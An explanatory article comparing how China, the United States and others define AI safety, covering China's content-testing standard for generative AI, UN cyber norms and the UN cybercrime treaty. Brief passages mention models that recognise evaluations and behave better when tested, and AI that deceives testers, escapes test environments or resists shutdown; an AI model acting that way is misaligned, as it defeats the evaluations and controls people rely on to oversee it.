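# What governments mean by AI safety: regime stability, loss of control and international agreements

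## The several meanings of "AI safety"

AI safety is a field of research and government policy concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1949, before the field existed, that machines able to learn might act against their makers' wishes. Governments took up the phrase in earnest in November 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park and the United States and China both signed a declaration there. But officials in different countries mean different things by the phrase, and one government may call another's safety measures censorship or an attempt to hold back a rival. These differences raise the question of whether governments can still make a worthwhile international agreement on AI, and what it could cover.

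*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence, defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. The definition has some international standing because an advisory panel commented on the report, and more than 30 countries and international bodies, including China but not the United States, nominated the panel's members. (An AI system consists of a model, which is a program that in most cases has learned its task from data, together with a chat window, filters and other parts.) The definition doesn't specify what counts as harm, or harm to whom. Governments have answered those questions in at least four ways.

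### Four things governments want to prevent

Much of what Chinese regulators do under the heading of AI safety is content control, meaning rules on what an AI system may say or show, which the state enforces on the developer or provider. Every government has some such rules, for instance against sexual images of children. In China they also serve political security, the official term for protecting the Communist Party's rule and the socialist system. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, summarises the Chinese technical standards for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. (A technical standard is a published document that sets common terms, test procedures or requirements.) Some of the risks they cover are familiar everywhere, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal data and breach of copyright.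 But CSET reads the standards overall as reflecting the leadership's concern about output that the Party finds objectionable. The broader term for what such rules protect is regime stability, meaning a government or ruling party's continued hold on power, when policy treats that hold as something to defend.

Misuse is a different worry, in which a person sets out to do harm and an AI system helps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now outperforms PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The paper had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from Tsinghua University, Huawei, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security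 Institute.

The third danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can arise without anyone intending harm. The cause researchers fear most is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Developers look for signs of misalignment with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. These tests are becoming less trustworthy because models can more often tell when they are being tested, and may behave better when they can.

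Misalignment is also a broader idea than it seems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes it as conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. A Chinese regulator could call a chatbot misaligned for criticising the Party without stretching that definition very far.

Lastly, officials use "safety" and "security" for protection against rival states. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and experts in both countries. In one, four American senators warn that foreign adversaries and terrorists could misuse the most powerful AI and threaten US national security. Another, the summary of a Senate bill, describes a plan to develop common AI standards with "like-minded countries" that also guard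 their research and intellectual property. Similarly, China's 2025 white paper on national security lists foreign control of some key technologies among the country's risks (rough translation posted in *New White Paper*, Erickson, 2025). Safety in this sense conflicts with the other three, because a government that fears a rival wants to keep its test results and accidents secret.

### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is quoted in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) as saying that in policy documents and industry papers it is sometimes unclear which one the writer means. A translator has to pick one, so English readers don't see the ambiguity.

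The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. Its Chinese drafters gave it an English title with the word "security", but CSET's translators wrote "safety" in most places. They explained in a note that the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems and say less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. That is a reasonable rule, but much of what English readers see described as a "safety" standard is about forbidden content. Wasil and Durgin wrote "security" when quoting the 2024 technical document on which the drafters built the standard.

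Other translators have instead used "security" for material that English speakers would call safety. *Translation* (2019), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, uses "AI Security" in the title of a Chinese white paper that introduces its subject with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Official English versions sometimes use both words. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, for example, uses "security" in its first principle. It comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity committee that the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls China's most influential AI standards body.

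English-language sources also define "safety" and "security" differently. Sixth Tone takes "safety" to mean human control over AI, and "security" to mean content security and defence against hackers. CSET's translators use "safety" for accidents and "security" for deliberate abuse. Bengio and colleagues include malicious use in safety and keep "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's code. Help with a biological weapon is therefore a safety problem for Bengio and colleagues but a security problem by CSET's rule. Forbidden political speech is "safety" in CSET's translation and "security" in Sixth Tone's account. Readers can't tell from the English word alone which danger a Chinese text is about, so the requirements in the text are a better guide.

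### The doctrine behind the word

Chinese policy has deliberately joined the two ideas since 2014, which makes their sharing a single word matter more. That year Xi Jinping set out a doctrine known in English as the "comprehensive", "holistic", "overall" or "total" national security concept. According to the glossary entry in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm*, Xi told officials to build one system covering political, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. They were to treat threats that armies cannot counter as seriously as military ones.

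Much of this predated Xi. Mao had warned that Western powers would try to overthrow communist states from within, and Party leaders took the fall of the Soviet Union as proof. Earlier leaders had also named dissent, protest and online media as dangers to the Party's hold on power. Xi turned these warnings into a framework with institutions and funding. By the Party congress of 2022, the government was spending more on internal security than on the military.

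The doctrine became law in 2015. Article 2 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, in DigiChina's translation, defines national security as the absence of danger to a list of things, with the "national regime" first, ahead of sovereignty, territorial integrity and the welfare of the people. Article 3 makes the people's security the purpose of national security work and political security its foundation. The official English abstract of the 2025 white paper likewise describes the people's security as the "ultimate goal" and political security as "the fundamental task".

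Political security comes first as the condition for everything else, while the people remain the stated goal. Decoding China, a glossary of Chinese political terms, connects the two by reasoning that no individual can be secure if the regime is not. An official who accepts this sees no conflict between protecting users and protecting the Party, and can use one word for both a forbidden answer about Taiwan and a machine that nobody can switch off without being evasive. Democratic governments have also been widening their idea of national security, but Blanchette writes in *Ideological Security as National Security* that they are still debating what should count, whereas in China Xi's 2014 speech set the terms.

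### What a definition decides

A vague definition of safety does little harm in a speech, but in an agreement the definition determines what the parties have promised, what will be tested, what counts as a breach and who may inspect. If two governments sign a treaty saying that "each party shall ensure that its AI systems are safe," and one takes "safe" to concern political content while the other takes it to concern loss of control, they have promised different things.

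| | Read as political content control | Read as loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What the clause covers | Services that answer the public | The most capable models, including any that a company uses only in-house |
| What testers look for | Forbidden answers to sensitive questions | Deception of testers, escape from a closed test environment, resistance to shutdown |
| What counts as a breach | A chatbot describes Taiwan's path to democracy | A company goes on running a model that its staff cannot reliably stop |
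| Who may inspect | The home government's internet regulator | Outside specialists with access to the model |

Each government could comply with the clause as it understands it while breaking it as the other government understands it. A Chinese company might pass every political test with a model that nobody had checked for deception. An American company might test its model thoroughly for loss of control and still offer a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party, which would put the United States in breach under the content reading. The difference over inspection is probably the hardest to settle, because a government that lets foreign specialists into its laboratories to look for signs of lost control also shows them how capable its models are. In arms control, verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, whereas engineers use the word for checking that a system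 works as specified.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each language version of a treaty carries equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise, and interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in all of them. If ordinary interpretation cannot remove a difference between versions, interpreters must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose. Such differences can have serious effects. An African refugee convention protects people who flee serious disturbances of "public order", but the French term is broader than the English, and the Arabic broader still, so a person's right to refuge may depend on the language in which a judge reads the convention.

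When a treaty's wording is broader in one language than in another, judges have sometimes adopted the meaning the two versions share. A chamber of the International Court of Justice did this when a treaty's English text had "interests" and the Italian had the equivalent of "real rights". A tribunal that read "safe" and *anquan* this way might keep accidents and loss of control and exclude political speech. But no court rules on the meaning of the Bletchley Declaration and similar statements, so each government interprets them for itself.

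### Three views of the disagreement

Some observers think the difference in meaning makes such agreements empty or harmful. Alex Colville argues this in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville notes that 10 of the 17 had also contributed to China's content standards, and concludes that "safety" in the pledge puts political security first. If he is right, a joint text would at best change nothing and at worst make censorship look respectable. Colville counts AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion among the catastrophic risks.

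The evidence about the companies does not fully support the conclusion. No company can legally launch a model in China without meeting the internet regulator's standards, so a developer has a strong reason to help write them, regardless of what it means by its promises to test for catastrophic risks.

Others hold that both sides share some fears and that negotiators can separate these from the rest. Wasil and Durgin found experts in China and the United States alarmed by AI that escapes human control or improves itself at runaway speed. Scientists from both countries have signed joint warnings at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II dialogue, in which experts or former officials meet without representing their governments. In the Singapore Consensus, Chinese and Western contributors agree on research into the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Ding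 goes further, suggesting that work on security can be a "building block" for safety, since China's registry of algorithms, introduced in 2022, could one day help regulate much more advanced AI.

This evidence is also limited. The Singapore contributors took part as individuals. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that such views exist close to both governments, but not how common they are. A harder test is whether officials acting on instructions from their governments can list the shared dangers and agree on what to do about each.

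A third position is that the political systems differ less than they seem to. American senators bring up foreign adversaries when they discuss AI risk. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the minister who wrote a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* covers both AI and online content as Minister for AI and Online Safety. Chinese regulators worry about privacy and copyright. If this view is right, every government's idea of AI safety includes concerns about content and rivalry, and China is only the clearest example.

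These rules differ in whom they protect. A ban on sexual images of children protects children, whoever is in power, while a ban on questioning the Party's monopoly protects the Party. To show that the systems are alike, one would have to find democratic governments using their rules to shield themselves from criticism or from losing office, not just regulating what AI may say.

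## An earlier dispute over words: information security and cybersecurity

Governments have already had a similar dispute over computer networks. Since the late 1990s Russia, and later China, have asked the United Nations for rules on "information security", which for them covers hostile ideas as well as hostile software. The United States and its allies preferred "cybersecurity", by which they meant protecting computers, networks and data against intrusion and damage. Both sides would call a virus that shuts down a power station a security problem, but Russian and Chinese officials might also say this of a foreign website that criticises their government. The two sides still reached several agreements, which are the closest precedent for an agreement on AI safety.

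### What Russia and China meant

Russia introduced its first UN resolution on information security in 1998. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) traces the policy to generals in Russia's electronic intelligence agency. One of them, the former KGB officer Vladislav Sherstyuk, oversaw the drafting of the Information Security Doctrine that Vladimir Putin approved in 2000. Its aims included preventing "illegal informational and psychological influences on the mass consciousness of society". Alexander Seger, who quotes this phrase in Just Security, sees the same aim of state control over what Russians read and hear in the version that Putin approved in 2016.

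The idea gained little support at the UN at first, but it did better in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security group that Russia, China and four Central Asian states founded in 2001. In June 2009 the six governments signed the group's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, which lists six threats. Four would have worried any government: information weapons, terrorism, cybercrime, and natural or man-made disasters that damage networks. Another is the use of a "dominant position in the information space" against other countries, a complaint aimed mainly at the United States. The remaining threat is the spread of information "prejudicial to the socio-political and socio-economic systems" of other states, or to their spiritual, moral and cultural life.

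Under an annex to the agreement, prejudicial information includes information "distorting the picture of the political and social system of a state", or of its foreign and domestic policy. The source of the threat can be a single person, so an exile's blog would qualify if the exile's home government thought it inaccurate. The agreement also defines some more familiar terms broadly. Cybercrime is the use of information resources "for illegal purposes", so posting a political opinion online is a cybercrime wherever the law forbids that opinion.

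### The draft codes of 2011 and 2015

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft *International Code of Conduct for Information Security*. Governments that joined the voluntary code would promise not to use networks for aggression or spread "information weapons". They would also promise to cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. Read literally, the last promise would commit a democratic government to help silence people on its own territory who criticise the Chinese or Russian government. The code recognised a right to find and share information, but only where national law allowed it.

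The sponsors, now joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised version in January 2015. Comparing the two texts, McKune finds that the revision replaced the reference to national law with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on these rights, but mostly quoted the treaty's list of permitted restrictions on speech. It left out privacy, although the sponsors had borrowed other wording from a UN resolution that stressed privacy. McKune concludes that regime stability was among the main concerns behind the code, and that the sponsors wanted to make their existing censorship look compatible with human rights law. The comparison supports this well, though McKune has to infer the motive.

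The sponsors' complaints about "dominance" became easier to believe in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed the scale of American surveillance. Other countries shared this grievance, but the General Assembly has never adopted either version of the code.

### An unofficial glossary

In 2010 a UN group of experts suggested more work on common terms and definitions. The EastWest Institute (an American think tank) and Moscow State University's information security institute attempted this unofficially. They published agreed definitions of 20 terms in 2011, including "cyber attack" and "cyber war", and had doubled the number by 2014.

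The project didn't settle whether hostile content is a security threat. Its members treated "cyber" matters as one part of the wider field of information and defined only that part. They described cybersecurity, roughly, as the ability of cyberspace to resist threats and recover from them. This let the Russian side keep its broader concept and gave the Americans a narrower one they could use. Although the Moscow institute was well connected through its director, Sherstyuk, governments did not adopt the definitions as their own, and the UN expert groups of 2013 and 2015 defined neither "cybersecurity" nor "information security". American and Chinese experts have since tried a similar exercise with AI terms.

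### Norms about particular acts

The UN groups made more progress by working around the disputed words. Their members were officials from a limited number of states, and they could issue recommendations only if everyone agreed. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), officials from 15 states, including the United States, Russia and China, mostly wrote about "ICT security" (ICT means information and communications technologies). They agreed that international law applies to states' use of these technologies. Russia and China got a statement that state sovereignty also applies, and Western governments got one that security measures must go together with respect for human rights.

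Two years later a group from 20 states went further in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which contains 11 voluntary norms, most of them about fairly specific conduct. The table compares these norms with the threats that Russia, China and their partners had listed in 2009.

| Threat in the 2009 agreement | Examples in its annex | Nearest UN norm of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
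| Information weapons and warfare | Disabling air defences or government systems | Do not damage another country's critical infrastructure; try to stop the spread of malicious tools |
| Information terrorism | Terrorist recruitment, propaganda and attacks | Consider how best to cooperate in prosecuting terrorist use |
| Cybercrime | Viruses, fraud, child pornography | Consider how best to cooperate in prosecuting criminal use |
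| Abuse of a dominant position | Hidden functions in exported equipment; monopolies | Try to prevent harmful hidden functions; nothing on monopolies |
| Harmful information | Distorted accounts of a country's politics; separatist ideas | None; states should respect freedom of expression |
| Disasters | Failures that disrupt public administration | Protect critical infrastructure, but only from ICT threats |

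Most items on the older list have some counterpart in the norms, but political content does not. The experts gave the code of conduct one sentence, in which they "noted" that its sponsors had proposed it. They also left some ambiguity that suited both sides. For example, the report repeats the principle that states must not intervene in each other's internal affairs. A Russian official can count foreign criticism as "intervention", while a Western lawyer would normally look for some form of coercion.

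The norms are also not binding, and the experts created no body to decide whether a state had broken one. They did not mention spying, and they referred to an "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law" without naming self-defence. The Cipher Brief reports that some states had blocked any mention of self-defence or of Article 51, the part of the UN Charter that protects it. The experts included some principles of humanitarian law, such as proportionality, but did not name that body of law, which limits what armies may do in war.

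### Why the 2017 round failed

The next group, with 25 experts, was supposed to explain how states should apply the norms and the law. It ended in June 2017 without a report. Its German chair, Karsten Geier, told diplomats at the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017) that the members had agreed on much, including procedures for notifying another state of an incident and asking for help. They remained deeply divided on parts of international law and on what should happen next. Geier sought a compromise for weeks after the last session, and most members, but not all, accepted the proposed terms.

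According to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, the talks failed over one paragraph of the draft, which dealt with self-defence, humanitarian law and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act). In *Explanation of Position* (2017), the American expert, Michele Markoff, insisted on clear statements about all three. Markoff argued that such rules restrain a state's response to an attack, and accused governments that rejected them of believing they could act in cyberspace without limits.

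The objectors gave a different account. *Back to Square One?*, published by the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, reports that Cuba's representative feared the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Andrei Krutskikh, Russia's expert, blamed political polarisation and said that any use of force in cyberspace was inadmissible. The legal case for leaving out self-defence was weak because, as Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* points out, the International Court of Justice had already found that the right applies whatever weapons an attacker uses. But a government could accept that finding and still worry that a UN text would make retaliation easier to justify.

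The governments disagreed about when force is lawful, a question that even perfect definitions would not have settled. None of these accounts attributes the failure to the meaning of "information security". The failure also did limited damage, since the 2013 and 2015 reports still stood and another expert group reached agreement in 2021, this time mentioning humanitarian law by name.

### The American and Chinese promise on commercial theft

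The United States and China made a still narrower agreement in September 2015, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. Xi and Barack Obama announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover political content or ordinary spying between governments, so the two leaders could make it without agreeing on what security meant.

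The evidence suggests that China kept this promise only in part. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the drop began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and FireEye also pointed to other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the army and American criminal charges against five Chinese officers. By 2018 American officials were saying publicly that China was breaking the agreement, and that December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

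The promise may therefore have reinforced a decline that was already under way, and it did not last. Its narrow scope did make violations easier to look for, because a security company can detect a break-in and see which files the intruders took. It is harder to prove why they took them, since plans for an aircraft engine, for instance, could help a country's air force as well as its airlines.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

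Russia meanwhile pursued a binding treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe already had one, the Budapest Convention of 2001, which more than 80 countries have joined. Russia helped to prepare it but refused to sign because it objected to a provision on access to data across borders. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal to negotiate a new treaty, which it adopted in December 2024.

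The negotiators also argued over the treaty's title. Russia rejected the word "cybercrime", although its own 2016 draft had used it, and asked for a phrase about using ICT for criminal purposes. Lawfare reports that Russia hoped the broader wording would help criminalise content. The negotiators put both terms in the 33-word title.

The offences are mostly familiar. As Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* explains, Russia wanted the treaty to cover extremism and subversion and got one about hacking and fraud. Governments that join must criminalise:

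- breaking into computer systems, intercepting data, and interfering with data or systems
- trading in tools for these crimes
- forgery, theft and fraud by computer
- sexual abuse images of children, grooming, and the sharing of intimate images without consent
- laundering the proceeds

Critics object chiefly to the rules on cooperation, which cover more crimes than the treaty's list of offences. Governments may ask each other for electronic evidence about any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. In some countries that includes criticising the ruler. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), from FDD, an American think tank that takes a hard line on Russia and China, calls the treaty a Trojan horse for suppressing dissent and warns that Russia could use it to force American help. The digital rights group EFF had earlier objected that the 2024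 draft risked criminalising protected speech and gave the police broad surveillance powers without strong safeguards.

Seger replies in Just Security that this is not the treaty Russia wanted. Its core comes from the Budapest Convention, and the negotiators rejected most of Russia's proposals. They also kept several human rights protections that Iran, with Russian support, had tried to remove. One of these allows a government to refuse help if it has substantial grounds to believe that a request aims to punish someone for their political opinions. Seger was executive secretary of the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention and so has an interest in the matter, but the treaty's text supports the reply on this point. It is hard to see how Russia could use the treaty to compel American help with a political prosecution, especially as the United States has not signed it.

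The refusal clause gives less protection to a dissident whose data is stored in a country willing to cooperate, because it does not oblige any government to refuse. Two authoritarian governments could already help each other without the treaty, but the treaty gives them a common procedure and a more respectable legal basis. Seger accepts that Russia may use the treaty to pursue critics at home and abroad.

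Soon after the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, expected the treaty to reach the 40 ratifications it needs without much delay. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) lists 96 signatures but only three ratifications as of 4 December 2026. The signatories include Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and India. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the treaty, and Russia plans to do so with reservations.

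Qatar's ratification shows that states can disagree about content even when the list is narrow. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Qatar does not consider itself bound by the three articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, because they conflict with Islamic law, national legislation and its social and cultural values.

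Russia will also have another chance to widen the treaty. When the General Assembly adopted the text, it ordered negotiations on a protocol that could add further crimes, and the first session is due in Vienna in January 2027. During the original talks, Russia asked for offences such as "incitement to subversive or armed activities". Anjum and Abdalla (2026) write in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments still disagree about how far independent groups may take part in meetings on how to apply the convention. These groups would be among the most likely to report misuse.

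### From networks to AI

Russia has kept its broader aim and extended it to AI. In March 2023 it proposed a full UN convention on international information security. According to PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, Russia's Foreign Policy Concept of the same year counts protecting Russian society from destructive foreign "informational and psychological influence" among the national interests. That November Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that Western models reflected Western values and often ignored Russian culture, and that their dominance in Russia would be dangerous. Russia's national AI strategy, which Putin amended in 2024, defines "trusted" AI as technology that meets security standards and rules out harm to people or damage to the interests of society and the state. The 2009 agreement defined information security similarly, as the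 protection of individuals, society and the state. A Russian negotiator could therefore sign a promise about "trusted AI" without giving up Russia's older idea of information security.

The cyber agreements suggest that a list of specific acts would leave less room for this, but AI makes such a list harder to write. Breaking into a power station and publishing a hostile article are separate acts, usually by different people. One AI model can do both, and the training that stops it from helping with a biological weapon can also stop it from criticising a president. Negotiators would have to specify which requests models should refuse.

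Loss of control is even harder to define as a prohibited act, because it can happen without anyone intending it. A useful promise would have to concern precautions, such as testing a model before using it. Some of the UN norms of 2015 are of this kind. Under them, states should encourage people to report software vulnerabilities, and should respond when another country asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure. Russia, China and the United States accepted those norms together but did not agree on any way to check that states were following them.

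## China's test for politically acceptable AI output

China already requires companies to test AI models before offering them to the public. The tests mostly check the content of the models' answers, and they turn the goal of protecting the Party's rule into word lists, sample sizes and pass marks.

Their legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only in-house does not have to comply, however capable the model is. Article 4 tells providers to uphold "core socialist values", a Party slogan that covers 12 values such as patriotism, democracy and harmony. The slogan is too vague to implement on its own,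 but the article also lists forbidden content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, discrimination and obscenity.

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, turned this article into a test, circulating a draft in October 2023 and publishing the finished technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is the English translation. In April 2025 the Standardization Administration of China issued a longer national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, with nearly the same numbers. The T marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but companies can hardly ignore it in practice, because it is meant to support filing, the procedure a service must complete with the CAC before launch.

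### The 31 risks

Both documents list 31 risks in five groups, in the same order. The table shows the minimum amount of testing for each risk.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Questions to refuse per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 | 20 |
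| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaks of trade secrets | None | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invasion of privacy, defamation, harm to physical or mental health | None | 20 | None |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | None | 20 | None |

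Democratic governments also have laws on most of these subjects, including privacy, discrimination, copyright, defamation and terrorism. The standard also has separate rules to protect children. For example, if a service is suitable for minors, guardians must be able to limit how long their children use it.

Only three of the 31 risks are plainly about regime stability: inciting people to subvert the state, harming national security or the national image, and promoting separatism or social instability. Two vaguer ones, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, could be used for the same purpose. But the three political risks are listed first and get more testing than most. A company needs at least 200 keywords and 50 test questions on subversion, but only 20 questions and no keywords on invasion of privacy.

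The standard describes each risk in a line or less, which leaves a lot open to interpretation. China Media Project examined sample questions that were sold as a supplement to the standard and that one of its main drafting bodies helped write. According to these questions, advocating human rights can threaten state power, academic research or public art can be a form of terrorism and extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China can endanger national security. The samples are not part of the official text, but they are probably a fair guide to how the drafters understood it.

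### Screening the training data

The procedure starts with the data a model learns from. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which here means any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it takes another sample and applies the same limit. A foreign newspaper's website would fail if one in ten of the sampled articles harmed China's national image, and the company then couldn't collect even the site's football reports and recipes.

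The company filters the remaining data with keywords, human checks and classifiers (models that sort material into categories). Staff then examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable. The 2024 document also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The national standard omits this ban, though many blocked sites would presumably fail the 5% test anyway.

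The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and providers must update it weekly. Providers also use keywords to check what people type, and must suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, whereas the national standard lets each provider choose a number and announce it. If a model runs on a phone or another device, the device must check the model's output and keep logs for later upload or export.

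### Testing the answers

Once it has a model, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and every language the service supports, and updates them monthly. Human checkers review the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software checks its answers to at least another 1,000. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in each check must be acceptable.

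A developer might meet that target by training the model to refuse every question about China. To prevent this, the standard calls for two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The developer samples at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. An approved chatbot therefore has to discuss Chinese politics, but in terms the authorities accept.

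Suppose that a company tests a new chatbot, finds a problem and retrains the model:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked by people | 1,000 | At least 900 acceptable | 940, pass | 930, pass |
| Answers checked by software | 1,000 | At least 900 acceptable | 925, pass | 915, pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 285 refusals | 291, pass | 279, fail |
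| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 15 refusals | 24, fail | 12, pass |

The first version fails because it is too cautious. For example, it might decline to explain how the National People's Congress works. Retraining makes the model more willing to talk in general, so it also answers some questions it should refuse. The company has to find a version that passes all four tests.

The pass marks are averages, so a model can pass while failing completely on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on separatism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that gave forbidden answers to all 25 but made no other mistakes would score 97.5%. The company also writes its own questions, so it can make them easy. Only the 90% rate is in the main text of the national standard. The refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix "for reference".

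The regulator probably asks for more than these numbers suggest. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes a Carnegie Endowment account in which special CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on whether they answered politically sensitive questions appropriately.

### The missing passage on long-term risks

For a short time, the requirements also mentioned dangers closer to loss of control. The February 2024 document told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also named the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. TC260 added this passage after the October 2023 draft, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), which does not contain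 it. By May 2024 the passage was gone from the opening overview and the requirements of the Standardization Administration of China's draft national standard, and the final 2025 version doesn't contain it either.

None of these documents explains the change. The passage had no test or pass mark, so it may have seemed out of place in a standard that companies have to prove they meet. TC260 still covered loss of control in its separate AI Safety Governance Framework, but the national standard sets no test for it.

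The final standard also omits an earlier requirement to assess how secure a company's supply of chips and software is. That requirement reflected another meaning of *anquan*, protection against foreign pressure.

### Filing and enforcement

Under the measures, companies must file any public service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning one that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This covers most chatbots. The company assesses its own service or hires an outside firm, then submits the report through the local branch of the internet regulator. If the company prepares its own report, the 2024 document requires at least three responsible people to sign it: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part of that assessment, though one person may sign in two of these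 roles. A company that builds on someone else's model must choose one that its developer has already filed.

Failing a test does not automatically end an application. The 2024 document requires the company to mark each provision as met, not met or not applicable, and to explain every failure. The company can argue that other measures have the same effect, or set out a plan to comply later. The document doesn't specify how many failures the CAC should tolerate, so officials have considerable discretion. A company must complete the filing before it can launch the service. After launch, a provider that finds illegal output must stop it, report it and correct the model, for instance by retraining it. The CAC can fine or close companies that break the rules.

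MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the filing procedure by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Local regulators had also registered 435 applications that run on filed models, through a simpler process. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 filings in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counts 72 more in March and April, bringing the total to 868. These figures cover only successful filings, so they do not show how often the CAC turns companies away.

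The CAC also runs campaigns against services already in use. It reported that during a campaign from April to July 2025, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. A larger campaign followed in 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that by July the authorities had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The totals do not separate political material from fraud or pornography.

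In their introduction to the Standardization Administration of China's standard, CSET's translators doubt that its stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Refusals and false answers in Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated them in up to 100 separate conversations per model. They chose subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, social media posts that Chinese censors had removed and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%.

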